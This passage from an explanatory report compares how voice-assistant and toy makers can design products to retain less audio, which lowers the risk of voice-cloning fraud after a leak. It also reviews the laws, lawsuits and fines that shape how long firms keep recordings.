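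The formula also counts each person once, although criminals can reuse a voice and its owner can't change it. If they use each targeted voice three times on average, and each attempt is equally likely to succeed, the fraud loss triples. Recording guests also increases the loss, because a device that stores four people's voices for each account exposes four sets of relatives and employers, though a guest whose name isn't in the file is harder to exploit.

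Retention also benefits users by improving speech recognition. If that improvement is worth $0.50 per user, on top of the maker's $1, the break-even point for fraud rises from 3.3% to 5%. The $0.50 is an average, and recordings differ widely in how much they improve the software. An hour of speech in a rare accent may help far more than another hour in a common one.

The age of the recordings also matters. A former customer's old commands may be worth only $0.05 a year to the maker, and fraud alone would outweigh that if criminals targeted one leaked speaker in 600. CNIL makes the same point about storage limits in general, that a company can't leak data it no longer holds on customers who left long ago. The maker in this example could have a good reason to keep this month's recordings from its current users, but almost none to keep the audio from a speaker that Ruth gave away three years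 ago.

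## Choosing a design that leaves less to steal

A maker can reduce the harm from leaks by improving security, which lowers q in the cost formula (the yearly chance of a leak), or by holding less audio, which lowers f (the share of leaked speakers whose voices criminals use). The seven designs below range from a product that sends no audio anywhere to a service that keeps all of it.

### Doing everything on the product

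With full on-device processing, the product itself detects the wake word, turns the audio into text, interprets the request, carries it out and clears the audio from its memory. A false activation sends nothing out of the home, and a thief who breaks into the maker's servers finds no speech there. To get Ruth's voice, the thief would have to steal or hack her speaker, and would have to do the same for each other customer.

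The main drawbacks of an offline device are the price of its hardware and the features it lacks. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) describes a system that translates speech offline on a small computer that has 4 GB of memory and costs less than $150. Translation is much harder than setting an alarm, so a simple product could use less powerful hardware. But a smart speaker with no internet connection can't look up the weather, and a cheap chip can't run the largest language models.

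Live Rewind, a feature of Apple's 2026 watches that shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text, works mostly this way. According to Apple, the watch and its paired iPhone process the audio in a sealed part of the chip that neither apps nor the operating system can read, then delete it immediately. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, which sends it to the cloud. Apple doesn't offer the feature to under-18s. The watches start at $399 and $799, according to TechSpot, and Live Rewind also needs a recent iPhone, so a toy maker could not easily copy this design at a toy's price.

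An on-device product can still leak speech if it saves recordings and includes them in a cloud backup, or if an update adds an online feature. Many products also send some requests to a server. Siri's settings show whether a device processes speech itself or sends the audio to Apple.

### Sending only the words

A product can turn speech into text on the device, discard the audio and send only the text to a server, so the maker can use a large language model to answer without ever receiving a voice recording. A thief would get transcripts, as a visitor to Bondu's console could have. A false activation would still send the maker the words of a private conversation.

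This design depends on how well a small device can recognise speech. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared more than 50 set-ups on eight collections of English speech. They compressed one model from 2.47 GB to 0.67 GB, and it transcribed live speech with an average error rate of 8.2% and a delay of about half a second. The most accurate model they tested had an error rate of 5.9%, but it took up 4.7 GB and processed each recording as a whole. When it transcribed speech in short chunks, its error rate rose to 10.5% and it couldn't keep up with the speaker without a graphics chip.

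These tests ran on 32 cores of a server processor, so they don't show that the small model would be fast enough on a smart speaker. The evidence is stronger for recent phones. In *WhisperKit*, Durmus, Okan and colleagues (2025) report an error rate of 2.2% for software that runs on Apple devices, lower than the rates for the three cloud services they compared it with. Most of the team worked for Argmax, which publishes the software.

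Results also vary with the kind of speech. Before compression, the model Banfic and colleagues chose got 2.3% of words wrong in clean audiobooks and 11.8% in meetings recorded from a distance, which are more like speech picked up from across a kitchen.

Children's speech is harder for software to recognise. Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025), in *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, adapted a small model to run on a cheap single-board computer, the Raspberry Pi. It processed speech in less than half the time the child took to say it, with a word error rate of 15.9%. If those errors fell at random, more than half of a child's five-word sentences would contain at least one. A toy that chats could often still guess the meaning, but one that teaches reading might tell a child that a correctly read word was wrong.

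Some improvements to speech recognition can happen on the device, although makers often say they need recordings to make them. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) describes a gap between cloud systems tuned for a particular subject and general models on small devices. Adapting the model on the device made it significantly more accurate, with no need to send speech to a central store.

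Some Echo speakers had a setting that kept most audio on the device, until Amazon withdrew it in March 2025. Tsai, in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, quotes Amazon's list of the features customers gave up by turning it on, which included live translation and automatic switching between languages. Even with the setting on, the speaker still sent audio for calls and messages, as well as the recordings a customer made to set up a voice ID. An assessor should check what a device still sends when a setting like this is on.

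Siri Recap, the watches' feature for taking notes on conversations, doesn't send a full transcript to a server. The watch encrypts the audio and passes it to the iPhone, which transcribes it in sealed hardware and condenses the text to less than half its original length. The phone sends the condensed text and some contextual information to a server, which writes a short summary. Apple says Recap doesn't label who said what, though a name spoken in the conversation may end up in the summary. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna (2026), who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, respects the engineering but thinks no chip design can solve part of the problem.

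### Deleting the audio once the server has answered

In this design, the product encrypts the audio and sends it to the maker's server. The server decrypts it, holds it in memory while the software recognises the words, and then erases it. The product can be cheap because the server does the speech recognition. Apple handles Siri requests this way by default when it can't process them on the device.

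If the server deletes each recording as soon as it has been processed, a thief who copied everything on it at one moment would get very little. Suppose a million customers each speak to their products for 60 seconds a day. On average, about 690 of them are talking at any moment (1,000,000 × 60 ÷ 86,400), so the thief would get one fragment from each of them, a few seconds long at most. But an intruder who stayed in the system for a day and copied requests as they arrived could get 60 seconds from every customer. Immediate deletion therefore protects what customers said before the break-in, but protecting what they say afterward depends on noticing the intruder.

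A maker that doesn't keep the audio can't train on it or replay a request that went wrong, so engineers may be tempted to start saving some of it again. A debugging log may save every request the software failed to understand, and a crash report may include whatever was in the server's memory. If an outside company does the speech recognition, it may keep its own copy under its own rules.

Settings can fail too. Tsai has also written about a bug that opted Siri users back in to sharing their recordings, and a customer who had switched sharing off would have had no reason to check again.

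Deleting the audio also doesn't delete the data the maker has computed from it, such as voiceprints. A service that recognises each member of a household needs their voiceprints long after the recordings used to create them are deleted. Storing the voiceprints only on the device would keep them out of a leak from the maker's servers.

### Processing audio where the operator can't read it

Ordinary deletion depends on the maker's staff and software working as they should. Sealed cloud hardware is meant to keep even the people who run the server from seeing the data. The usual process has four steps.

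1. The customer's device gets a signed record of the software running on the server. A chip in the server produces the signature.
2. The device checks the record against a list of approved software and stops if it doesn't match.
3. The device encrypts the request so that only the sealed part of that server can decrypt it.
4. The server processes the request in protected memory, encrypts the reply and erases the data.

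A thief with an administrator's password should get only encrypted traffic. In ordinary cloud processing, the same thief could read requests as they arrived.

Apple's version, *Private Cloud Compute*, introduced in 2024, rules out keeping personal data after the reply, including in logs or for debugging. Gruber (2024) quotes Apple explaining that engineers also can't log in to inspect a running server, because the system has no remote shell or interactive debugger. Apple also requires "non-targetability", which means that an attacker should not be able to single out one customer's requests and steer them to a compromised server.

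In June 2026 Apple extended its Private Cloud Compute system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the requirements are the same but the hardware now includes Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and a Google security chip. According to The Next Web, the rebuilt Siri handles simple requests on the device, sends harder ones to Apple's servers, and runs its largest model on Google Cloud. Google had announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* (Clarke, 2025) says the company promises the same privacy as processing on the device.

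That promise is too strong, because a flaw in the sealed hardware or the approved software could expose everyone whose requests pass through them, whereas a failure of on-device processing exposes one household. The customer also has to know which requests get this protection. Siri Recap sends condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, but Apple says in its general description of Siri that audio goes to "Apple servers", which could include ordinary ones.

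Most toy companies couldn't build such a system, but renting one is becoming easier. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has previewed sealed virtual machines that use cheaper graphics chips than earlier ones did. A toy company would still have to write software that keeps no logs and find faults without seeing the requests that caused them.

### Storing a disguised voice

A maker that wants recordings for training can try to remove the speaker's identity first. Speaker anonymisation software extracts the words from a recording, often with the pitch and rhythm, and generates new audio in a different voice. The maker keeps the new version and deletes the original. Anyone who cloned the voice in the stored recording would get the replacement voice, not the original speaker's.

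Researchers test voice anonymisation systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, held in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The attacker has other recordings of the speaker and a copy of the anonymisation software. They anonymise those recordings too, train a speaker-recognition program on anonymised speech, and use it to judge whether two recordings come from the same person. A higher equal error rate means more privacy, and at 50% the program does no better than chance.

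*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 competition, which had 36 entries. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) introduced a stronger attacker for the 2026 competition. The attacker's program was first trained on about 9,000 hours of speech that other software had converted from one voice to another. The organisers also published scores for four existing English systems as a baseline.

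| System | Attacker | Error in re-identifying speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2024 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Most private 2024 entry | 2024 | 49.5% | 3.8% |
| DP-VOXLET, most private setting | 2024 | 41.2% | 3.4% |
| LiveAnon | 2024 | 32.3% | 4.3% |
| Original speech | 2026 | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Most private English baseline | 2026 | 21.3% | 4.4% |
| LiveAnon | 2026 | 18.0% | 4.3% |

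The most private 2024 entry transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read out the text. That removed nearly all trace of the speaker, but also most of the emotion. Software that sorted speech into four emotions was right 71% of the time on the original speech and 31% on the anonymised speech. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

A system's privacy score depends heavily on the attacker used to test it. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2024 and 2026 tests on the same system, and its privacy score fell from 32.3% to 18.0%. The 2026 test also includes pairs of speakers of different sexes, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the 2024 figure was probably too high. Earlier, when researchers competed to break four 2024 systems that had scored above 40%, the scores fell to the 20% range.

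*DP-VOXLET* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which most of these systems lack. But its score of 41.2% comes from the 2024 attacker, so a stronger attacker might lower it too.

At an error rate of 18%, the program would recognise 82% of genuine matches but also wrongly accept 18% of non-matches. A thief who compared one recording of Ruth with a single anonymised clip from each of 10,000 customers would get about 1,800 false matches to rule out. Having many clips from each customer would narrow the search.

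The thief in this example already has a real recording of Ruth and could clone her voice from that without the leak. The challenge is therefore a better test of privacy than of fraud risk. By matching the recordings, the thief could learn what Ruth had said to her speaker, which could help in a scam. The scores do not measure whether someone could reconstruct Ruth's original voice from the disguised version, so an assessor should ask for a separate test of that.

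The test speech is also easier than what a smart speaker picks up. Tomashenko and colleagues note that it consists of clean English audiobooks, read by one person at a time, and includes no children. Results also differ between languages. One of the 2026 baselines, which reads out a transcript in a new voice, scored above 45% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.7% in English, and its average word error rate was 22%. Some people can also remain easy to recognise even when the average score is good. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) found leaks of identity that the equal error rate had not shown.

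Anonymising speech as it arrives takes computing power. LiveAnon, which does this, adds a half-second delay and ran on a powerful graphics card, which no smart speaker has. If the maker runs the software on its servers instead, the real voice still has to reach them first, and the protection is lost if somebody keeps the original recordings to check the results. The software also leaves the words unchanged, so a command such as "call Dad" can still be heard in the new voice.

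### Adding noise to hinder cloning

Software can add protective noise to a recording, making small changes that listeners barely notice. People can still recognise the voice, but the changes make a cloning program misread it, so the clone sounds poor or resembles somebody else.

Adding noise to recordings to hinder voice cloning appeals to people who have to publish their voice, such as actors and podcasters. A device maker could also add it before storing recordings, which would cost little. But the protection doesn't last. Cimpanu (2026), in *Voice cloning defenses still weak, can be bypassed*, reported that researchers in San Antonio had removed the noise added by five protection tools and restored the voices well enough to get past the defences 23% to 45% of the time. *De-AntiFake* (2025) had already found that existing tools were vulnerable, and warned of a "false sense of security".

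A maker can improve the protective noise on its own files but not on copies a thief already has. The thief can keep those copies until better removal software is available, and Ruth's voice will still be useful then. An assessor should therefore count a recording with protective noise the same as one without it.

### Keeping recordings for a short time

With short retention, the server stores each recording with an expiry date, and a program deletes it after that date. The maker can use recent audio to investigate faults or measure accuracy. A thief gets every recording that hasn't yet been deleted.

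As an illustration, suppose Ruth gives her speaker 20 three-second commands a day, which adds up to 60 seconds of speech. Her flatmate gives it two commands a week.

| Recordings kept for | Ruth | Her flatmate |
|---|---|---|
| Only while the server answers | Up to 3 seconds | Up to 3 seconds |
| 1 day | 60 seconds | Usually nothing |
| 30 days | 30 minutes | About 26 seconds |
| 2 years | About 12 hours | About 10 minutes |

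Cutting retention from two years to one day removes 99.9% of Ruth's stored speech. But Jin and colleagues found that most of the gain in similarity comes in the first 8 to 12 seconds of speech, so the remaining minute may still be enough to clone her voice. Deleting each recording on completion leaves at most one 3-second command, which is probably too short to clone it.

For a regular user, the longest time recordings can safely be kept is the amount of speech needed for a clone divided by the amount recorded per day. If a clone needs 10 seconds of speech, the limit is four hours for Ruth and nearly 12 days for her flatmate. A one-week limit would protect the flatmate and most guests, but not Ruth. If better software needs only 4 seconds, Ruth's limit drops to 96 minutes.

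A maker could get a similar benefit by making it harder to gather one person's commands. When customers agree to share Siri recordings, Apple labels the recordings with a random identifier that changes several times an hour, according to its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*. If Ruth's 20 commands were spread over the day, most identifiers would cover only one or two of them, or 3 to 6 seconds of speech. The thief could still try to group the clips by voice, but would have to compare clips from millions of customers, and the clips would be too short to match reliably.

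Short retention is most likely to fail because of backups. If the maker deletes recordings after a day but keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, a thief who reaches the backups gets about half an hour of Ruth's speech instead of a minute. Old test systems cause the same problem, as they did at CloudPets. One solution is to encrypt each day's recordings with a separate key and destroy the key when those recordings expire. This makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups, but a thief could still get the recordings if someone has saved the key or an unencrypted copy.

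### Keeping everything, with strong security

In the last design, the maker stores recordings indefinitely but encrypts them, keeps the keys in a separate system, and gives access only to the staff and programs that need it. A log records who opened each file.

Encryption makes the files on a stolen disk unreadable, but someone who takes over an authorised employee's account, or the program that trains the speech recogniser, can still get everything because the system decrypts the files for them. Encryption also can't prevent the maker's own mistakes. One of Tsai's earlier posts is about Amazon sending a customer's Alexa recordings to a random person.

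End-to-end encryption is stronger because only the customer's devices hold the keys. Apple uses it to sync saved Recap summaries. But the maker can't read or train on files stored this way, so storing them is useful only to the customer.

Apple's opt-in programme for Siri falls between short and indefinite retention. Apple may keep recordings for up to two years, and longer for the small share that staff have reviewed. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio, although outside service providers may store the data. Reviewers may also see related details, such as the names of the customer's contacts. The main protection is that customers have to opt in. If 1% of 10 million customers did so, a leak would expose 100,000 voices instead of 10 million, and the maker would still have a large collection to learn from. But volunteers' accents may not represent those of all customers, so the maker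 might need to recruit and pay people with accents its software handles badly.

Storage itself costs almost nothing, so a maker that never deletes recordings will hardly notice the bill. Ruth's 12 hours of speech would take up about 130 MB if the maker compressed it to 24 kilobits per second. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing it would cost about a quarter of a cent a month.

### Checking a maker's claim

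An outsider can often prove that a maker kept a recording, but can rarely prove that it didn't. Each check can miss failures that others find, so an assessor should use several.

A data-flow test measures what leaves the product. The tester connects the product to a router that records its traffic, then says a command. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic but not its size. A three-second command takes up about 9,000 bytes as compressed audio, while the text "set an alarm for seven" is only 22 characters. A large burst after each command therefore suggests that the product is sending audio. The test should run for days, because a product could save recordings and upload them overnight. It should also include the exceptions, such as calls and voice enrolment. The test can't show what the server does with the audio.

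An outsider can test whether the server deletes data by saying an unusual phrase to the product, deleting the history, waiting for the promised period and asking the maker for a copy of all the data it holds on the account. If the copy includes the phrase, deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the maker may have deleted the phrase, or may not have searched its backups or its suppliers' systems.

Apple customers can also export a log of the requests their device sent to Private Cloud Compute. The log helps to show which features use the cloud, but it is only as reliable as the Apple software that writes it.

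Published code allows a deeper check because researchers can look for any place where the software saves a request. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide for Private Cloud Compute, along with the source code of key parts and a tool for running the server software on a Mac. The signed record from the server lets researchers check that it is running the published software, which they could not do from the source code alone. Documentation can lag behind the product, however. In July 2026, when the expansion to Google Cloud was already under way, InfoQ reported that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

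An auditor can search a maker's internal systems for recordings that should have been deleted. A good audit takes a random sample of those recordings and looks for them in backups, logs, test systems and suppliers' systems. If the auditor looks for 300 and finds none, we can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of deleted recordings survive in the systems searched. For a maker that has deleted 10 million recordings, that could still leave 100,000. The auditor also sees the systems only at the time of the visit, and can't search a system that nobody mentions.

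Deletion logs provide evidence of deletion between audits. Each entry gives a recording's identifier and deletion time, and the maker can store the log so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Gaps would show that the deletion program had stopped running. But an entry proves only that the program deleted one copy, and others may remain.

These checks can't rule out other copies. An employee may have taken one home, or a thief may have copied the recording before the maker deleted it. The checks also can't guarantee that a future update will keep the same design. The easiest claim to test is that a product never sends audio, because detecting a single audio upload would disprove it.

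### The designs side by side

A maker can combine designs. For example, a smart speaker could handle alarms and lights itself, send harder requests to sealed hardware, and keep recordings only from paid volunteers. Except in its last column, the table describes each design when it works as intended.

| Design | What a thief gets from the maker | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full on-device processing | No speech | Better chips, fewer features | Cloud backups, updates that add online features |
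| On-device recognition, text sent | Transcripts, if kept | Better chips, more errors with distant or young speakers | False activations, exceptions for calls or voice ID |
| Cloud processing, immediate deletion | A few seconds from people speaking at that moment | No audio for training or finding faults | Debugging logs, suppliers' copies, an intruder who stays |
| Sealed cloud hardware | Encrypted traffic | Specialised servers, harder fault-finding | Flaws in the chips or approved software |
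| Stored audio with a disguised voice | The words, in another voice | Computing power, lost emotion, more word errors | Saved originals, stronger re-identification |
| Short retention | Recent speech, often enough to clone regular users | Less audio for training | Backups, voiceprints kept after the audio |
| Indefinite retention with encryption and access controls | Nothing readable from a stolen disk, everything from a hijacked account | Security staff and systems | Stolen logins, staff misuse, files sent to the wrong person |

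## Choosing rules that make firms keep less

A device maker chooses the most profitable design, which can mean giving up a safer one. On 28 March 2025 Amazon withdrew "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", the Echo setting that had kept most audio on the speaker. In an email to customers quoted by KIRO 7, the company said its generative AI features relied on its cloud's processing power.

### What Amazon's decision shows

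Amazon told the New York Post that fewer than 0.03% of customers had used the setting, according to WFTV. Outsiders cannot check that figure. It covers all customers, but the setting worked on only three Echo models, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. If one customer in 20 owned one of those models (an invented share), up to 0.6% of the people who had the choice may have used the setting.

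That is still very low, but those people had to find the setting and give up features such as live translation. The figure shows that few customers will go looking for privacy and give up features to get it, but we can't tell from it how many would have switched the protection off if Amazon had turned it on for everyone.

If customers who had used the old setting did nothing, Amazon switched them to "Don't save recordings", according to BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*. Their audio now goes to Amazon's servers, which delete it after processing, and they lose voice ID.

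Generative AI explains why Amazon wants to receive the audio, but Amazon can evidently run an AI service without keeping it. In October 2026, Amazon (2026) said that its new Bee wearables, which use AI to summarise conversations, process audio in real time and then delete it. Alexa keeps recordings unless the customer chooses otherwise.

This evidence doesn't show how much the recordings are worth to Amazon. It may have dropped the old setting because few people used it and a second way of processing speech was expensive to maintain. The default matters more to a regulator than Amazon's motive, because a rule that only requires makers to offer a privacy setting could leave more than 99% of recordings unaffected.

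### Three tests for a rule

A rule can change how a maker designs its devices only if it changes how much the maker expects to pay. Anyone assessing a rule can ask whether it requires proof that a leak caused a particular scam, and whether the maker's costs rise as it keeps more audio and fall when it deletes some.

The number of people with enough speech on file to clone their voices is a better measure of the audio kept than gigabytes. A maker charged by the gigabyte could pay less by compressing its files, without protecting anybody. People whose files include a name or a relative's phone number should count for more.

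### Negligence claims

To win a negligence claim, a person normally has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a loss. Ruth's father lost money but can't connect the loss to the maker. Ruth can show that her recordings leaked from the maker, but she has lost no money.

The US Supreme Court's ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes Ruth's position harder. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could seek damages in federal court for the false entries. For the other 6,332, the risk that the bureau would send out their reports later was not enough.

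If a thief has copied Ruth's voice but not used it, she looks more like the second group. Some lower courts have since distinguished between data that criminals might get and data they already have. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), a federal appeals court let a former employee sue after a ransomware gang put her details on the dark web. On that reasoning, people whose recordings are known to have been stolen have a better case than people whose recordings were only left in an open database.

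Firms are also less likely to be sued over a breach when it causes no financial loss. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014), a study of US federal lawsuits, found that the odds of a firm being sued were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm. When voice recordings leak, the people who lose money are not the ones who were recorded, so a firm may avoid the lawsuits that an equally costly leak of card numbers would bring.

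Lawyers suing over the Mercor theft are trying to avoid having to find a scam that resulted from it. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* counted at least seven class actions by 23 April 2026. Besides negligence, the claims include breach of an implied contract and unjust enrichment, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. Under those two theories, applicants can argue that Mercor broke a promise to protect their data or unfairly kept money it should have spent on security.

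They may not get to make the argument in court. ClaimsHero's *Mercor Data Breach Claim* says that Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration, though ClaimsHero recruits claimants and so has an interest in the question. If the 40,000 people settled for $5 each, near the top of the range for the largest US breaches, Mercor would pay $200,000. Smaller groups may get more per person, but even a settlement 50 times larger would be only 0.1% of the $10 billion that PYMNTS says Mercor is worth.

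### Making the maker pay without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the legal economist Steven Shavell explained why this can matter even if courts judge carelessness perfectly. Drivers decide how much to drive as well as how carefully. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so the rule gives them no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident they cause, so they also consider whether each trip is worth the risk.

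A device maker's security is like how carefully someone drives, and the amount of audio it keeps is like how many miles they drive. In a negligence case, a court may examine the maker's passwords and encryption without asking why it still had audio from a speaker that Ruth gave away three years ago.

Suppose a device maker has good security, but each former customer's recordings still cause an expected fraud loss of $0.30 a year and are worth $0.05 a year to the maker. Under negligence, the maker keeps the recordings because it doesn't have to pay for the fraud. Under strict liability, it deletes them because it would expect to pay $0.30 a year if it kept them. A court could get the same result under negligence by treating pointless retention as careless, but it would have to know what the recordings were worth to the maker.

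Shavell's result depends on the injurer paying for the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but Ruth's father would still have to prove that the leak caused his loss. If only one payer in 100 could do that, the maker's expected cost would fall from $0.30 to $0.003, and it would keep the recordings.

Courts could lower the standard of proof, but then a maker might have to pay for scams that used a public video rather than a leaked recording. That could deter it from keeping recordings that help people with unusual accents. It would be fairer for the maker to pay each victim in proportion to the probability that the leak caused their scam. In the earlier example, where a leak caused 10 of 110 scams, each victim who lost £4,000 would get about £364, and the maker would pay £40,000, the total damage it caused. Researchers would still need to estimate how many scams would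 have happened without the leak.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) introduces strict liability for software, including AI. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble gives a voice assistant as an example of a digital service that counts as part of a product, and it treats weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. A talking toy with an open database could well be defective under these rules.

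But the directive does not cover money lost to fraud that uses leaked recordings. It provides compensation for death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The preamble distinguishes destroying data from leaking it, and states that privacy infringements and "pure economic loss", such as money lost without any injury or damage to property, do not by themselves trigger liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reads the directive the same way for AI agents that lose a customer's money.

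Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a parent who developed a diagnosed illness after a fake kidnapping call might have a claim. The claim probably would not cover the ransom, because the parent lost that money through the deception rather than the illness.

The directive helps with attribution, but only for the harms it covers. A court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A similar rule for fraud losses would not help a victim with a 9% probability of causation, but it might help one whose daughter had no public audio, because the probability in that earlier example was 58%.

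The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were still divided over whether to bring such rules back.

Ruth has a better route in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It gives a right to compensation to "any person" who suffers damage because a firm broke the law. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation has to prove its security was adequate. A year later, in a case about Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that losing control of personal data is enough to count as damage, and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

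Ruth could therefore claim without waiting for a scam. If a maker lost the recordings of 10 million people and each was entitled to €100, it would owe €1 billion if they all claimed, though most people never do. Her father could argue that "any person" includes him, but he would still have to show that the leak led to the call.

### Fixed damages in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) avoids the problem of causation because a person can sue without showing that anyone misused their data. Before a firm collects a biometric identifier, which includes a voiceprint, it must tell people in writing and get their written consent. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data. A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

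Damages can reach billions of dollars. In November 2025 a federal judge allowed a class action over Alexa's voice ID to go ahead on behalf of people in Illinois. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), Amazon admitted that about 1.18 million users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled. Damages would total about $1.18 billion at $1,000 per user, or $5.9 billion at $5,000. Amazon denies breaking the law. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, recorded no settlement by 7 October 2026, with mediation due later that month.

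Amazon's enrolment screens asked for permission to "create, use, improve, and store your Voice ID". The plaintiffs object that the screens never used words such as "voiceprint" or "biometric identifier", so part of a case worth over a billion dollars depends on the screens' wording. If Amazon had used the right words and got written consent, it could have kept the same voiceprints with much less legal risk.

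BIPA's main weakness as a way to reduce retention is that a maker can satisfy the consent rule with a better form and then has little reason to delete anything early. The Act does require a firm to destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the firm, whichever comes first. But each use restarts the three years, as under Miko's rule, so a firm can keep an active user's data indefinitely unless someone enforces the purpose limit.

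Consent also defeated a lawsuit over voice data in California. Kimery (2026) reports in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* that a judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff had authorised the data's use. A guest whose voice the product picks up has signed nothing, so consent protects a maker least when its product has recorded bystanders.

### When a recording counts as a voiceprint

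BIPA covers voiceprints but not ordinary recordings. *Delgado v. Meta* has made the boundary less clear. A Facebook user in Illinois claimed that Meta had collected her voiceprint when she used audio features on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her.

In June 2026 Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* quotes her view that it does not matter whether Meta identified the plaintiff, because "BIPA applies if it could". There was evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and systems that match people by probability. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

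If other courts agree, makers will have a reason to store audio separately from accounts and not to build tools that could connect them. That would also make stolen recordings less useful for fraud. A maker could also delete the audio, but that would not cancel a claim that it had already collected a voiceprint unlawfully.

*Delgado* is less useful after a leak. In an earlier ruling in 2024, the court dismissed a claim that Meta had failed to protect biometric data. Biometric Update's *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision* explains that past and possible future cyberattacks did not make it plausible that Meta's security fell below the industry standard. The plaintiff's claim about how Meta collected her voice was more successful.

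Other cases are testing how widely the Act applies. Duane Morris, in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), expects a class of Siri users in Illinois to number in the millions. *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints* (Robert, 2026) reports that customers sued Walmart in August 2026 over voiceprints it allegedly took from phone calls.

Nine more lawsuits, in federal court in Chicago, accuse firms including Apple, Amazon, Meta and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs of training AI on the voices of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers as saying that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". Fixed damages remove the need to prove a loss, but plaintiffs still have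 to prove that the firm they are suing used their voice. That should be much easier for Ruth, because the company that made her speaker has an account in her name.

The main objection to fixed damages is that they can be unrelated to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a firm broke the Act each time it scanned somebody. White Castle, a burger chain whose staff scanned their fingerprints to see their payslips, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to up to 9,500 people. The state changed the law in 2024 so that each person can recover only once, whether a firm has made one voiceprint of them or thousands.

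### Settlements over unwanted recordings

Users of Siri and Google Assistant sued, claiming that the assistants had activated by mistake and recorded private conversations, and that other people or companies had received the recordings. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a settlement announced in January 2025, with users receiving at most $20 per device. A year later, Google agreed to pay $68 million. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

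These cases could be brought without a scam or a leak to criminals. But the payments depend on how many people owned the devices, so a company that kept each recording for a day would not necessarily have paid less than one that kept it for years. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings collected before October 2019, and this requirement probably did more than the payment to reduce the harm from a future leak.

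### Fines and orders to delete

A regulator can act before anyone suffers a loss. In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete them when parents asked. The FTC said Amazon had used the data for its own purposes and exposed it to unnecessary access. The Justice Department announced a $25 million penalty, which Amazon had agreed to, and an order on the company's future conduct. Amazon disputed the claims and denied violating the law.

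Amazon's sales in 2023 were about $575 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the $25 million penalty roughly every 23 minutes. The order may have mattered more than the penalty. It required Amazon to delete children's inactive accounts and tell users about its retention practices, according to Security Magazine's *FTC charges Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings*. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* adds that the order barred Amazon from using voice data to create or improve any data product after a customer had asked Amazon to delete it.

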